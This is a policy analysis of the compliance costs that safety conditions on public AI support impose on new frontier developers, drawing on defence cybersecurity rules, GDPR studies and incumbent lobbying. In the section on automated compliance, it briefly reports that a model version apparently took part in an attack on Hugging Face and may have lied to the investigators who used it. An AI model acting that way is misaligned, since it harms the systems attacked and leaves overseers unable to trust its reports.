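The most demanding document a government could ask for is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a frontier model, with the example objective of keeping the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. The developer would need test results, expert opinions and forecasts to support this. It would also have to prepare a new case once the model had improved beyond a set margin, so the cost would recur with every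 major model and some updates. An entrant could write a simple version fairly cheaply if its model is plainly too weak to do serious harm, but a stronger model would need a much longer argument.

### Costs that a budget can miss

Delay may harm an entrant more than any fee. Evaluators told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks to study a model, and that they often share a single, strictly limited connection to it. Those complaints concern the established companies. Evaluators most want to test those companies' models, so a new company with a less capable model may have to wait longer for a good evaluator.

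One team's chips cost almost $5 million a month at the price Korea pays. An entrant that left its chips idle for a month while waiting for a test would lose many times the price of a basic audit. A sensible developer would start training its next model instead, but would still lose a month of sales from the finished one.

Evaluators may also turn work down. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an auditor is usually a much smaller business than a developer or an insurer, and that a lawsuit could cost it far more than it earned in fees. An auditor might therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems. A condition that names one approved evaluator is especially dangerous for an entrant, because the entrant has no alternative if that evaluator is busy or declines.

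Staff time is easy to overlook because it rarely appears on an invoice. When PerceptIn's engineers answered officials' questions, the company recorded their pay as research spending. A startup's best engineer can therefore spend two months on paperwork without the startup recording any compliance cost.

An entrant may also not know what result will pass. The entrant in the earlier example would make $20 million with an unconditional award. If the conditions are equally likely to cost it $5 million or $25 million, the average cost is $15 million, which leaves an average profit of $5 million. But the entrant would also have a 50% chance of losing $5 million, and a startup with little cash may not survive that. An incumbent can easily take the same risk. Publishing a clear pass mark would help the entrant even if the average cost stayed the same.

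### Adding up a modest set of conditions

The table gives a rough first-year budget for an entrant that releases one frontier model. It assumes the government asks for repeated agent tests, a basic outside audit, ordinary commercial security for the weights and a good written record.

| Condition | One-off | Each year | Each model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated agent tests | | | $0.1 million | Hugging Face, rounded up |
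| Basic outside audit | | $0.3–0.6 million | | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Security equipment | $1 million | | | Assumed |
| Five security staff | | $2 million | | Assumed |
| Written records and questions | | | $0.3 million | AstraZeneca's hours at an assumed $150 |

The total is $3.7 million to $4 million in the first year, and $1 million less in later years. If the entrant would have hired two of the security staff and bought half of the equipment anyway, F falls to between $2.4 million and $2.7 million.

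This cost is about 9% of what Korea spends on chips for one team in six months, which would deter few serious entrants, but it is more than a third of the largest British allocation, which might deter many. A government therefore needs to compare the cost of its conditions with the size of its own award to tell whether entrants can afford them.

The estimate is most sensitive to security. Twenty more security specialists would add $8 million a year, while doubling the number of test runs would add at most $100,000. Someone trying to make conditions cheaper for entrants should look at the required security level before cutting tests.

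### Whether compliance is small next to computing

Defenders of conditions often reply that these sums are trivial compared with the cost of training. Hugging Face's article calls the cost of evaluation "a rounding error" for language models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who was lead author of RAND's report on weights, cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. These models are several years old, and today's largest training runs probably cost much more. The modest budget above would be about 4% of a $100 million training run.

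The reply is right about developers that spend this much, as long as the conditions are modest. But an entrant decides by comparing F with N + S, the amount it would have left after taking the award and before paying for the conditions, rather than with its training bill. If an entrant spends $100 million on training and expects to have $3 million left, conditions that cost $4 million would keep it out, even though they are only 4% of the training bill.

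Wu and Liu make a similar point with a simulation of two companies' accounts. When fixed compliance costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000, a company with $2 million of revenue goes from a profit margin of 13% to a loss of 7%. The margin of a company with $20 million of revenue falls only from 22% to 20%. They call the larger company a tech giant, but real incumbents are far larger, and their margins would barely change. The figures, including the tripling of fixed costs, are assumptions, but the arithmetic is sound.

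Whether an entrant can meet the conditions also depends on the kind of support it receives. It can use free computing to run tests, but not to pay an auditor or a security engineer. A startup with $7 million of free computing and $1 million in the bank could fail to meet conditions that cost $2.5 million, even though the award is worth much more. Comparing the cost of the conditions with the cost of computing is therefore most misleading when the government pays for the computing.

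The reply also gets weaker as training gets cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that training with 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million in 2023 and that the cost will steadily fall as prices drop. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. If an entrant can train a good model for $10 million instead of $100 million, the same $2.5 million of conditions rises from 2.5% to 25% of its training bill. The entrants with the cheapest methods, which a government might most want to support, would therefore pay the most relative to their size.

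### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will soon do much of the work of compliance. Its two authors say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect AI agents to run safety tests, look for weaknesses in other models, handle parts of cybersecurity, file reports and correspond with regulators. As this work gets cheaper, having a large compliance department should become less of an advantage.

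They also propose an "automatability trigger", which would delay a rule until software can do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, a law on exporting dangerous models would take effect only once a tool could identify the models covered by the law with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation. They say that testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon currently depends heavily on human experts, whom a small company may not be able to afford. They accept that a trigger could come too late if models develop dangerous abilities before the tool is available.

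Some checks are already very cheap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in the tasks that make up AI tests, at about 60 cents per task, or $200 to $400 for a test with 500 tasks. AI can therefore review a lot of technical material cheaply, although checking a test is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous.

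METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was harder. Investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents, too many for three people to read in six days. TNW reports that a version of the same model took part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. An entrant that uses automated checks may still have to pay people to confirm the results.

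Tests may also get more expensive even as AI gets cheaper, because evaluators have to write longer and harder tests as models get better at the existing ones. According to Hugging Face's article, researchers can cut the cost of older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, they have cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

An AI agent can't guard a building or shorten a required six-month wait before a developer releases its weights. But software could do some of the other work. If it cut the cost of half of the $25 million set of conditions from the start of this section by 90%, F would fall to $13.75 million, and the entrant would make $6.25 million instead of losing $5 million. If the conditions were mostly for guards and secure buildings, F would hardly change and the entrant would still stay out.

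## What happened to small firms under comparable rules

No published study appears to have measured how safety conditions on public AI support affect the entry of new developers. There has been little to study, since no company appears to have signed a lease on the Biden order's terms and the known terms of current programmes contain almost no safety conditions. The closest evidence comes from other industries and is mixed.

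### Cybersecurity as a condition of defence contracts

The closest case is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which makes security a condition of winning many US defence contracts. Level 1 covers basic information about a contract, Level 2 covers data that is sensitive but not classified, and Level 3 adds protection against the most skilled and best-funded hackers. A company can avoid these requirements by not bidding, so CMMC works more like a condition on public support than a mandate.

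Most of the security duties are older than CMMC. Contractors that handled sensitive data had to meet the standard behind Level 2 by the end of 2017, but the department had no general system for checking, and its inspector general found that contractors were not meeting it consistently. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security schemes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and also found that companies left more gaps where a scheme's checks or penalties were poorly developed. CMMC added checks to the existing duties, and depending on the contract, a company assesses itself, pays an approved outside assessor or submits to a government assessment.

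The rule that the Department of Defense (2024) published to set up the programme has separate cost estimates for small and larger firms.

| Requirement | Small firm | Larger firm | Small firm's cost as a share of larger firm's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 | 148% |
| Level 2 self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 | 76% |
| Level 2 outside certification, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 | 89% |
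| Level 3 government assessment, over three years | $12,802 | $44,445 | 29% |
| Level 3 security measures, one-off | $2.7 million | $21.1 million | 13% |
| Level 3 security measures, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million | 12% |

Outside certification at Level 2 costs small and large contractors nearly the same amount. It would cost a contractor with $5 million in annual revenue about 0.7% of that revenue, and one with $500 million less than 0.01%, so the smaller firm would pay about 90 times as much relative to its revenue.

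The department estimated higher Level 1 costs for small firms because it assumed they would hire outside IT help at $260 an hour, while larger firms would use their own specialist at $97. Most of the cost of certification is also for outside help. A small firm would spend $101,752 in the first year, including about $46,000 on IT contractors and $31,000 on the assessor. Most of the rest would pay for 126 hours of a director's time, or about three working weeks.

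The Level 3 estimates show that the security measures themselves can be much smaller for a small contractor, because it has fewer machines and simpler networks. An AI entrant may not get the same saving, because if a company of thirty has trained a frontier model, its weights are as valuable to a thief as those of a company of three thousand.

### Why the official estimates differ

The US Small Business Administration (SBA 2026) estimates that total compliance costs can reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs outside certification, nearly six times the defence department's estimate. For a small firm that can assess itself, it estimates costs of up to about $388,600, more than ten times the department's estimate.

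Much of the gap probably comes from what each agency counted. The defence department left out the cost of Level 1 and Level 2 security measures, because earlier rules already required them. It also assumed that every firm would pass at the first attempt. SBA describes its figures as total costs, so they presumably include the security measures. But including those measures can't easily explain why the agencies differ on the extra cost of outside certification. The defence department estimates that it costs about $67,000 more than self-assessment, while SBA's figures imply about $205,000 more. Either SBA expects assessors to charge much more, or the firms that need certification have more to fix.

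Neither set of figures comes from a survey of what firms paid. The defence department says its estimates are averages based on internal expertise and public comments, not market prices. SBA's wording suggests that its figures are near the top of the range, and it published them in a statement praising the programme's suspension.

When estimating costs, the defence department assumed that firms had obeyed the earlier rule, even though its inspector general had found that many had not. A firm that had ignored the rule faced the full cost of catching up when someone checked. Officials who assume that an AI entrant already follows good security practice will similarly underestimate how much the conditions on public support add to its costs.

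### How the department phased the scheme in

The department planned to introduce CMMC over three years. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025. Outside certification was to follow a year later, then Level 3 in 2027 and full implementation in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*, by the accounting firm BDO, reports official estimates that the scheme would affect 1,104 small entities in its first year, 18,554 in its third and 229,818 from its fourth year onward. Most small suppliers would therefore have had several years to prepare.

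New suppliers got less help. A company needs the required status by the time it wins a contract. One commenter asked for extra time for new bidders, but the Department of Defense replied in its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) that the programme does not provide for it. A bidder with certain gaps can win a contract with a conditional status and then has 180 days to close them.

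This timing is harder on a newcomer than on an existing supplier, which can pay for certification out of its current defence work and use it to bid for many contracts. A newcomer has to spend the money before it knows whether it will win anything. If certification costs $100,000 and a newcomer has a one-in-five chance of winning its first contract, its expected certification cost is $500,000 per contract won, unless it can reuse the certificate for later bids.

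The department considered letting firms qualify after they had won, but rejected the option because a winner might not qualify in a reasonable time and could delay the whole project. It also refused to set an easier standard for small firms, reasoning that stolen information does the same damage whatever the firm's size.

### Whether small suppliers left

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended outside certification, four months before it was due to become a general requirement. The department said that compliance "is forcing innovative companies out" of the defence industry. SBA said that the pressures had caused many firms to "leave or consider leaving" defence work. Neither agency gave a count in its announcement, and SBA did not separate firms that had left from those that had only considered it.

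Some suppliers had told reporters much the same thing earlier in the year. In Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026), small and mid-sized aerospace and defence companies said they were reconsidering defence work because of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for audits. This is believable evidence of pressure, but a company that wants a rule withdrawn has a reason to threaten to leave.

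The department could have known much more about how its rules affect small firms. In its 2024 cost analysis, it explicitly left out new entrants and firms that stop working with it, and assumed that after the seventh year arrivals and departures would cancel out. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Small Business Defense Contractors* (2026), an announcement by the small-business association NSBA, says that the department's small business office surveyed firms about their readiness in October 2025, but it contains no results.

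The shortage of assessors may have worried firms as much as the price. SBA says that about 100 approved assessors would have had to serve more than 120,000 small businesses, or 1,200 each. That overstates the load, because many of those firms could have assessed themselves. The defence department's schedule had about 2,600 firms of all sizes getting outside certification in the programme's second year, or 26 per assessor. The assessors could probably have managed that, as long as firms due in later years did not all book early.

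A public request for information drew more than 1,100 responses. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said more than half of them favoured a pause and some reform. People who dislike a rule are more likely to write in about it, so the responses are not a fair sample of suppliers. But a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, found that most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin has a commercial interest in that result, and a survey of current suppliers misses those that have left.

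So CMMC is good evidence that checks cost small firms nearly as much as large ones, but weak evidence that they drive small firms out. It is better evidence of how an expensive condition fares politically. In 2021, after complaints about costs, the department halted an earlier, five-level version, then cut it to three levels and allowed more self-assessment. In September 2026 it told its contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from contracts. By late October its task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Six years after the first version, outside certification had never become a general requirement. If small firms can't afford a condition, the government may withdraw it, and then it protects nobody.

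### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a mandate that took effect in May 2018, limits how companies can collect and use personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines what happened to the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. It records which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect.

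A week later, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the rise came from suppliers that use personal data, and from larger relative shares for companies owned by Google and Facebook.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the 17% figure in *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent* as its main European example of rules that favour large firms. It leaves out Johnson and colleagues' finding that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. They lasted only among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators examined most closely. The full record supports the critics' case much less strongly than the first week's data alone would.

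The study measured which suppliers websites chose to drop, not the cost of compliance. Websites may have trusted a famous company more than an unknown one to obey the law. If so, an official certificate could help an unknown entrant by giving cautious customers a reason to trust it. The defence department expected something like this with CMMC, and thought some firms might seek certification early to stand out from competitors.

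*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found much larger effects on entry. In data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

They then built a mathematical model of the market to estimate GDPR's long-run effect. Developers can't easily predict which apps will become popular, so when fewer developers try, some of the apps that never get made would have been popular. In the model, GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit to users by about a third.

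The halving of entry is alarming and is the strongest evidence for the critics in any of these studies, but it is a poor guide to AI support. Many apps are made by one person and earn almost nothing, so a small extra burden is enough to make their developers give up. A company that has raised tens of millions of dollars to train a model won't abandon it because it has to fill out a form. The law also applied to the whole app store at once, which makes its effect harder to separate from that of other changes at Google.

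R Street also reports that small IT firms' profits fell by 12% after GDPR, compared with 4.6% for large ones. This fits the fixed-cost argument well. But under the entry test described earlier, lower profits keep a firm out only if they turn an expected profit into a loss, and most of these firms presumably stayed in business.

### Which firms spend the most on compliance

If the critics are right, the smallest firms should spend the largest share of their money on compliance. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) tested this in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They combined job records from individual US workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of each job's tasks to estimate the share of wages spent on complying with government rules.

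Compliance costs averaged 1.34% of a firm's wage bill. The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell, so it was highest for mid-sized workplaces. The smallest had a lower share than the simple fixed-cost argument predicts, probably because many rules exempt small firms and inspectors rarely visit them. Above 500 employees, economies of scale reduce the share.

The measure probably understates what small firms pay, however, because it covers wages but not bills from outside consultants. In the CMMC estimates, payments to IT contractors and assessors make up about three-quarters of a small contractor's first-year certification cost, compared with less than half of a larger firm's. A study of wages would therefore miss most of the small firm's spending. The measure also covers only existing firms, so it leaves out founders who looked at the rules and never started one.

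If small firms do relatively well because they are exempt, a condition on AI support with no exemption removes their advantage, and the fixed-cost argument applies to them in full. An entrant that succeeds also won't stay small for long. It may reach several hundred employees just as its exemptions run out, while its revenue is still a tiny fraction of an incumbent's.

### Evidence that regulation does not explain fewer new firms

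New businesses have made up a shrinking share of all businesses in the United States for decades, and growing regulation is an obvious possible cause. In *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) compared the amount of federal regulation in each industry with its rates of business formation, job creation and job destruction. They measured regulation with RegData, a dataset that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects.

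Goldschlag and Tabarrok concluded that federal regulation could not explain the decline in start-ups. They found that the decline was not concentrated in the industries where rules were heaviest or growing fastest, as it should have been if regulation were the cause. Business formation also fell in lightly regulated industries.

This is a serious problem for the argument that fixed costs lead directly to fewer entrants. The CMMC estimates show that the fixed costs are real, but founders also consider customers, capital, staff and competitors, any of which can matter more. In AI, the price of chips is likely to matter most. A developer that can't raise $100 million for a training run won't enter the market, whether the conditions cost $4 million or nothing. Rules also burden existing firms, some of which may leave and make room for new ones.

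The critics reasonably reply that a word count treats a trivial duty and a ruinous one as equal if both use "shall", and that the data leave out state and local rules. A comparison across the whole economy can also easily miss a single expensive rule that blocks entry in a small industry, and frontier AI has very few firms.

The same objections apply to some of the evidence on the critics' side. R Street points out that the number of community banks in the US fell by 30% between 2012 and 2019, after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. But small banks had been disappearing through mergers and failures since long before the reforms, so the decline alone doesn't show how much the law added to it. By contrast, Goldschlag and Tabarrok compared industries with more and less regulation.

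I would not average these findings, even loosely: they measure different things.

Someone judging a programme should use the CMMC figures to estimate costs. The studies of entry are a reason to check whether its conditions keep new firms out, instead of assuming the answer.

### What carries over to AI support

Of the evidence from comparable rules, the pattern of costs applies most closely to AI. Checks and paperwork cost a small firm almost as much as a large one, and the small firm is more likely to have to pay outsiders to do them. An AI entrant should expect the same pattern with audits and security assessments, although its total costs will be higher. The modest set of conditions priced earlier costs $3.7 million to $4 million in the first year, more than six times SBA's highest figure for a defence supplier.

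Exit rates under these rules don't apply to public AI support, because a developer can refuse an award and stay in business. Refusals may be more common than exits were, since a company usually loses much less by turning down an award than by leaving a market. A government's conditions could therefore put no companies out of business and still leave it with few applicants.

Most of these rules also came without funding for compliance. App developers, for example, received nothing towards the cost of complying with GDPR. Defence contractors can try to recover the cost of certification through their prices, but only if they win the contract. A public AI award can directly cover the cost of meeting its conditions if part of it is paid in cash.

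Korea's programme is also much smaller. It has three teams left, whereas GDPR affected millions of apps and CMMC would have reached more than 200,000 small entities. If one team withdrew, no statistical test could show whether a safety condition was the reason, but officials could ask all three teams directly.

### Signs that conditions are keeping entrants out

A programme can check whether it is excluding small developers as early as its first round, as long as it starts keeping records before applications open. The most useful record is of applications that companies begin and then drop. Suppose 20 small developers and 10 large ones start an application, but only 8 small ones and 9 large ones finish. If the programme then funds 4 from each group, its published results will look fair, because about half of the finished applications in each group succeeded. The records of unfinished applications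 would show that 60% of the small developers gave up, compared with 10% of the large ones.

CMMC similarly requires assessors to enter details in a government database before an assessment, so the department can see which assessments are scheduled or under way. An AI programme could track applications in the same way, with a simple website that records the last page each company completed.

Data on awards by firm size are easier to collect, but they need a baseline. The defence department has a good one from fiscal years 2019 to 2021, when small firms made up 75% of the companies that won contracts containing its main cybersecurity clause and received half of the awards. If certification pushes small firms out, those shares should fall after it takes effect. An AI programme could compare its awards with those from an earlier round without conditions, or with the mix of companies that first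 asked about applying.

A programme should count new developers separately from small firms, since a new developer can be as large as LG and a long-established small company may not be trying to reach the frontier. If it reported only the share of small firms, its figures might not show that it was losing the entrants it was meant to help. It should also report the value of awards as well as their number, since a count alone would not show that one grant to an incumbent was worth far more than ten small vouchers.

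Slow approval can hurt a startup more than any fee, so officials should record how long each application spends with the company, an outside evaluator and the government. If small developers wait longest for evaluators, the programme needs more evaluators, and weakening the tests won't help much.

These records will not include developers that read the conditions and never applied. Officials can find some of them by contacting companies that attended briefings or asked for the application documents. They should ask which term put each company off and what it expected that term to cost. A developer may blame a security condition when it actually struggled to fund the rest of the project, so a written quote from an assessor is better evidence than a complaint.

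## Whether incumbents lobby for safety rules to keep rivals out

In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation, and that it mostly ends up serving them. An established firm may even want a rule that limits entry more than it wants cash from the government, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Stigler noted that this problem goes away if the industry can limit who qualifies for the money.

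A safety condition on public AI support could keep new developers out without banning them from applying. If only incumbents could meet the condition, they would get all the computing time.

Stigler mostly treated an industry as a group with a common interest. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs, which explains why a single firm might want a rule that hurts its competitors. Suppose a new rule costs every developer $5 million a year. A small developer that earns $3 million a year in profit leaves the market, and its customers bring an incumbent $8 million a year in extra profit. The incumbent gains $3 million a year overall, even after paying to comply with the rule. It can also benefit if the small developer stays but has to charge more, because the incumbent can then raise its own prices.

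The strategy can also fail. The incumbent may gain nothing for its $5 million if the small developer makes $20 million a year and can pay the same amount to stay in the market, or if the rule exempts small developers.

Also in 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how self-interested firms find respectable allies. His example was laws in parts of the United States that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because legal shops had to close. Politicians could vote for the laws and mention only the Baptists. Economists now call any such coalition "bootleggers and Baptists".

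Within a single AI company, researchers may sincerely fear a disaster while executives welcome paperwork that slows competitors. It is therefore more useful to ask how a proposed rule would affect new developers than whether the company supporting it is sincere.

### What US lobbying reports show

Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, supported a 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, while smaller companies such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's main brand. The economists Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger describe the case in the online magazine ProMarket.

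To find out whether this is a general pattern, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, studied the reports that US lobbyists must file by law. Of almost 2.3 million reports from 1999 to 2020, they kept the 127,850 that dealt with subjects such as environmental, labour and product rules and came from companies in a database of mostly listed firms. They sorted 3,086 of these by hand, according to whether the company supported stricter rules, opposed them or took no clear position, and used them to train software to sort the rest.

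The software found a clear position in about 34,000 reports and labelled 97% of those as support. Among the reports with a clear position that the economists sorted by hand, only 79% were supportive. The software may have labelled too many reports as support, or the two sets of reports may have differed. Macedoni and Weinberger say they later checked a separate sample by hand and found no sign of systematic bias.

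Companies with a larger market share were more likely to support stricter rules. A company with an extra 10 percentage points of market share was 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to support them, depending on which of two sorting methods was used. The link with sales was much weaker. A company with ten times the sales of another in the same sector was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support them.

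However, the link with sales was stronger in concentrated industries. The estimates imply that ten times the sales was associated with about 4 points more support in an industry as concentrated as one with four equal firms, and practically no more in one as fragmented as a hundred equal firms. This fits the theory, since driving out one competitor is worth more when there are only a few. Frontier AI also has only a few developers.

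Whether firms lobby for a rule also depends on the type of cost it raises. In Macedoni and Weinberger's mathematical model, large firms lobby for rules that raise fixed costs, because these can drive smaller firms out. Neither large nor small firms have a reason to lobby for rules that only raise the cost of each unit sold. An annual audit is mostly a fixed cost, so requiring one is the kind of rule the model predicts a large developer would support.

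Companies with a lot of physical capital or debt were more likely to oppose stricter rules, while those with more intangible assets, such as knowledge and software, were more likely to support them. It is unclear which side AI incumbents would take, because they have both valuable know-how and, increasingly, expensive data centres.

In a newer version, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) used over 20,000 reports and again found more support among larger firms, but the effect is now much bigger. They write in ProMarket that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of sales raises the probability of support by 12 percentage points, holding capital constant. Large companies tend to own more physical capital, which pushes them towards opposition, so controlling for capital should reveal a stronger link with size. The sample is also different, since every report in it mentions specific regulatory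 costs. The direction of the result seems fairly solid, but the size of the effect clearly depends on the method.

They also tested three other explanations for the newer result. Large companies might support rules to shape the details, advertise their quality or improve their reputation. None of these explained the link with company size. They did not measure whether managers sincerely believed that a rule would prevent harm, which would be very hard to do.

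The study offers little evidence about startups because it mostly compares large companies with larger ones. Supportive companies had average annual sales of about $25 billion, and opponents about $18 billion. The study is a good reason to take the lobbying charge seriously, but judging a particular AI rule still requires looking at what the companies asked for.

### How to tell protection from concern

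The most useful test of whether a company backs a safety rule to keep rivals out is whether its preferred threshold exempts small rivals. A rule can't raise the costs of a rival it doesn't apply to. But entrants want to grow, and a rule that begins to apply just as an entrant catches up could still protect the leaders.

If a company already publishes its test results, a law requiring every developer to do so would cost it almost nothing, so it could support the law either out of concern for safety or to hold back rivals. Its support is better evidence of concern for safety when it does not yet meet the requirement and complying would cost it substantial money or give an outsider power over its decisions.

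If a company opposes a stricter version of a rule, that is evidence that it isn't trying to raise its rivals' costs. A company that only wanted to burden smaller rivals would often do better with the stricter rule, as long as the extra cost didn't grow with a company's size. But its opposition doesn't show that it is acting in the public interest. It may be protecting itself from the regulator more than from competitors, or it may have honest doubts about giving a government more power.

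Charging every developer the same flat fee to cover compliance favours incumbents. If companies instead contribute to a fund in proportion to their revenue, incumbents pay most of the cost.

These tests work best on detailed proposals. A speech in favour of "regulation" has no threshold to check.

### OpenAI, Google and the early calls for regulation

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. Later that month OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

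That exemption would have protected most small AI companies, but an entrant would have needed a licence at about the moment it became a serious competitor. A licence is also a stronger barrier than a duty to publish, because a developer can't operate while it waits for a decision. Of the incumbents' proposals discussed in this section, OpenAI's licensing idea best fits the critics' accusation. Its cost can't be estimated, since Altman gave no exact threshold or fee.

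In June 2023, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as automatically high-risk under the AI Act, a classification that would have brought heavier duties. Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others wanted the EU to regulate the businesses that build products on AI models instead of the companies that supply the models.

This lobbying was self-interested, but it would not have kept new model developers out, because they would have escaped the same duties as OpenAI and Google. The costs would have fallen on the model suppliers' customers, many of them much smaller companies. The lobbying looks more like an attempt to pass on the cost of regulation than to raise rivals' costs.

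OpenAI published a more detailed proposal for US federal law in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specifies how federal law would override state laws (preemption) far more fully than it specifies thresholds, measurement methods or the organisations that would assess developers. It therefore leaves open the questions that matter most to a new developer, such as who is covered and who does the tests.

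Preemption itself could help entrants by replacing several state laws with one national rule. This would remove some fixed costs, which saves a small developer more relative to its size. But some entrants would be worse off if the national rule covered developers that state laws exempt.

### Anthropic and California's SB-53

Anthropic endorsed SB-53 in September 2025, before the governor signed it. The company said it would prefer federal rules but powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so Anthropic was not asking California to burden small startups.

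The law's requirement to publish a safety framework added little to Anthropic's costs, though, because the company had been publishing its own since 2023. Its endorsement passes the threshold test but is weak evidence of the company's motive.

SB-53, which Anthropic endorsed, also set up planning for CalCompute, a public computing reserve that might give Anthropic's future competitors cheap computing time. No safety conditions were yet attached to the reserve. Anthropic may have cared only about the rest of the law, but a company determined to keep entrants out would have had a reason to object to CalCompute.

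Anthropic has also raised the revenue level at which it thinks rules should apply. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that in 2025 the company suggested covering developers with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) set the revenue figure at $500 million and counted only revenue from AI. Under the second proposal, a rival with $200 million of AI revenue and modest research spending would be exempt. An incumbent that wanted the rules to reach smaller rivals would lower the threshold.

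### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members. One of its three tiers, "frontier developer", covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The other two tiers also have financial criteria.

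The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. Comparing its financial limits with the annual limits in other proposals can therefore make them look higher or lower than they are.

| Proposal or tier | Training computation | Revenue | Spending | Needs both revenue and spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
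| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion on AI in 36 months | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion on AI in 36 months | Yes |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million a year from AI | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | No, either is enough |

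A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, explain how it protects its model weights and pay for an annual independent audit. A government-licensed organisation would also assess very large developers. The thirty-person startup from earlier sections would be far below both thresholds.

Well-funded entrants are harder to classify because the two proposals can treat them differently. Suppose an entrant earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI. After three years it has earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion, so the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer, while Anthropic's framework would exempt it. Anthropic's framework would cover an entrant that spends $1.2 billion a year and has no revenue, but that entrant could not become a large developer under the FRONTIER Act until it started selling something.

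The bill counts amounts that a developer pays or incurs for AI development, including security and evaluation, toward the threshold. Free computing time from a government would probably not count, because the developer hasn't paid for it. An entrant with a big public award might therefore stay below the threshold for longer than a rival that rents the same chips.

The bill's deadlines work against late entrants. Developers that are already large when the law passes would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. A developer that crosses the threshold after that would have only 90 days. It could prepare in advance, but it would still have to find an auditor in a market where incumbents already had long-standing arrangements. Giving every new large developer a year would be a simple fix.

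The responsible official at the Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and could raise them but not lower them. This also protects entrants, because lobbyists who wanted to extend the duties to smaller companies would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

The bill's sponsors say they want to spare small firms. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Franklin said the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and not startups. The bill's text mostly supports his claim, except for the well-funded entrant in the first example.

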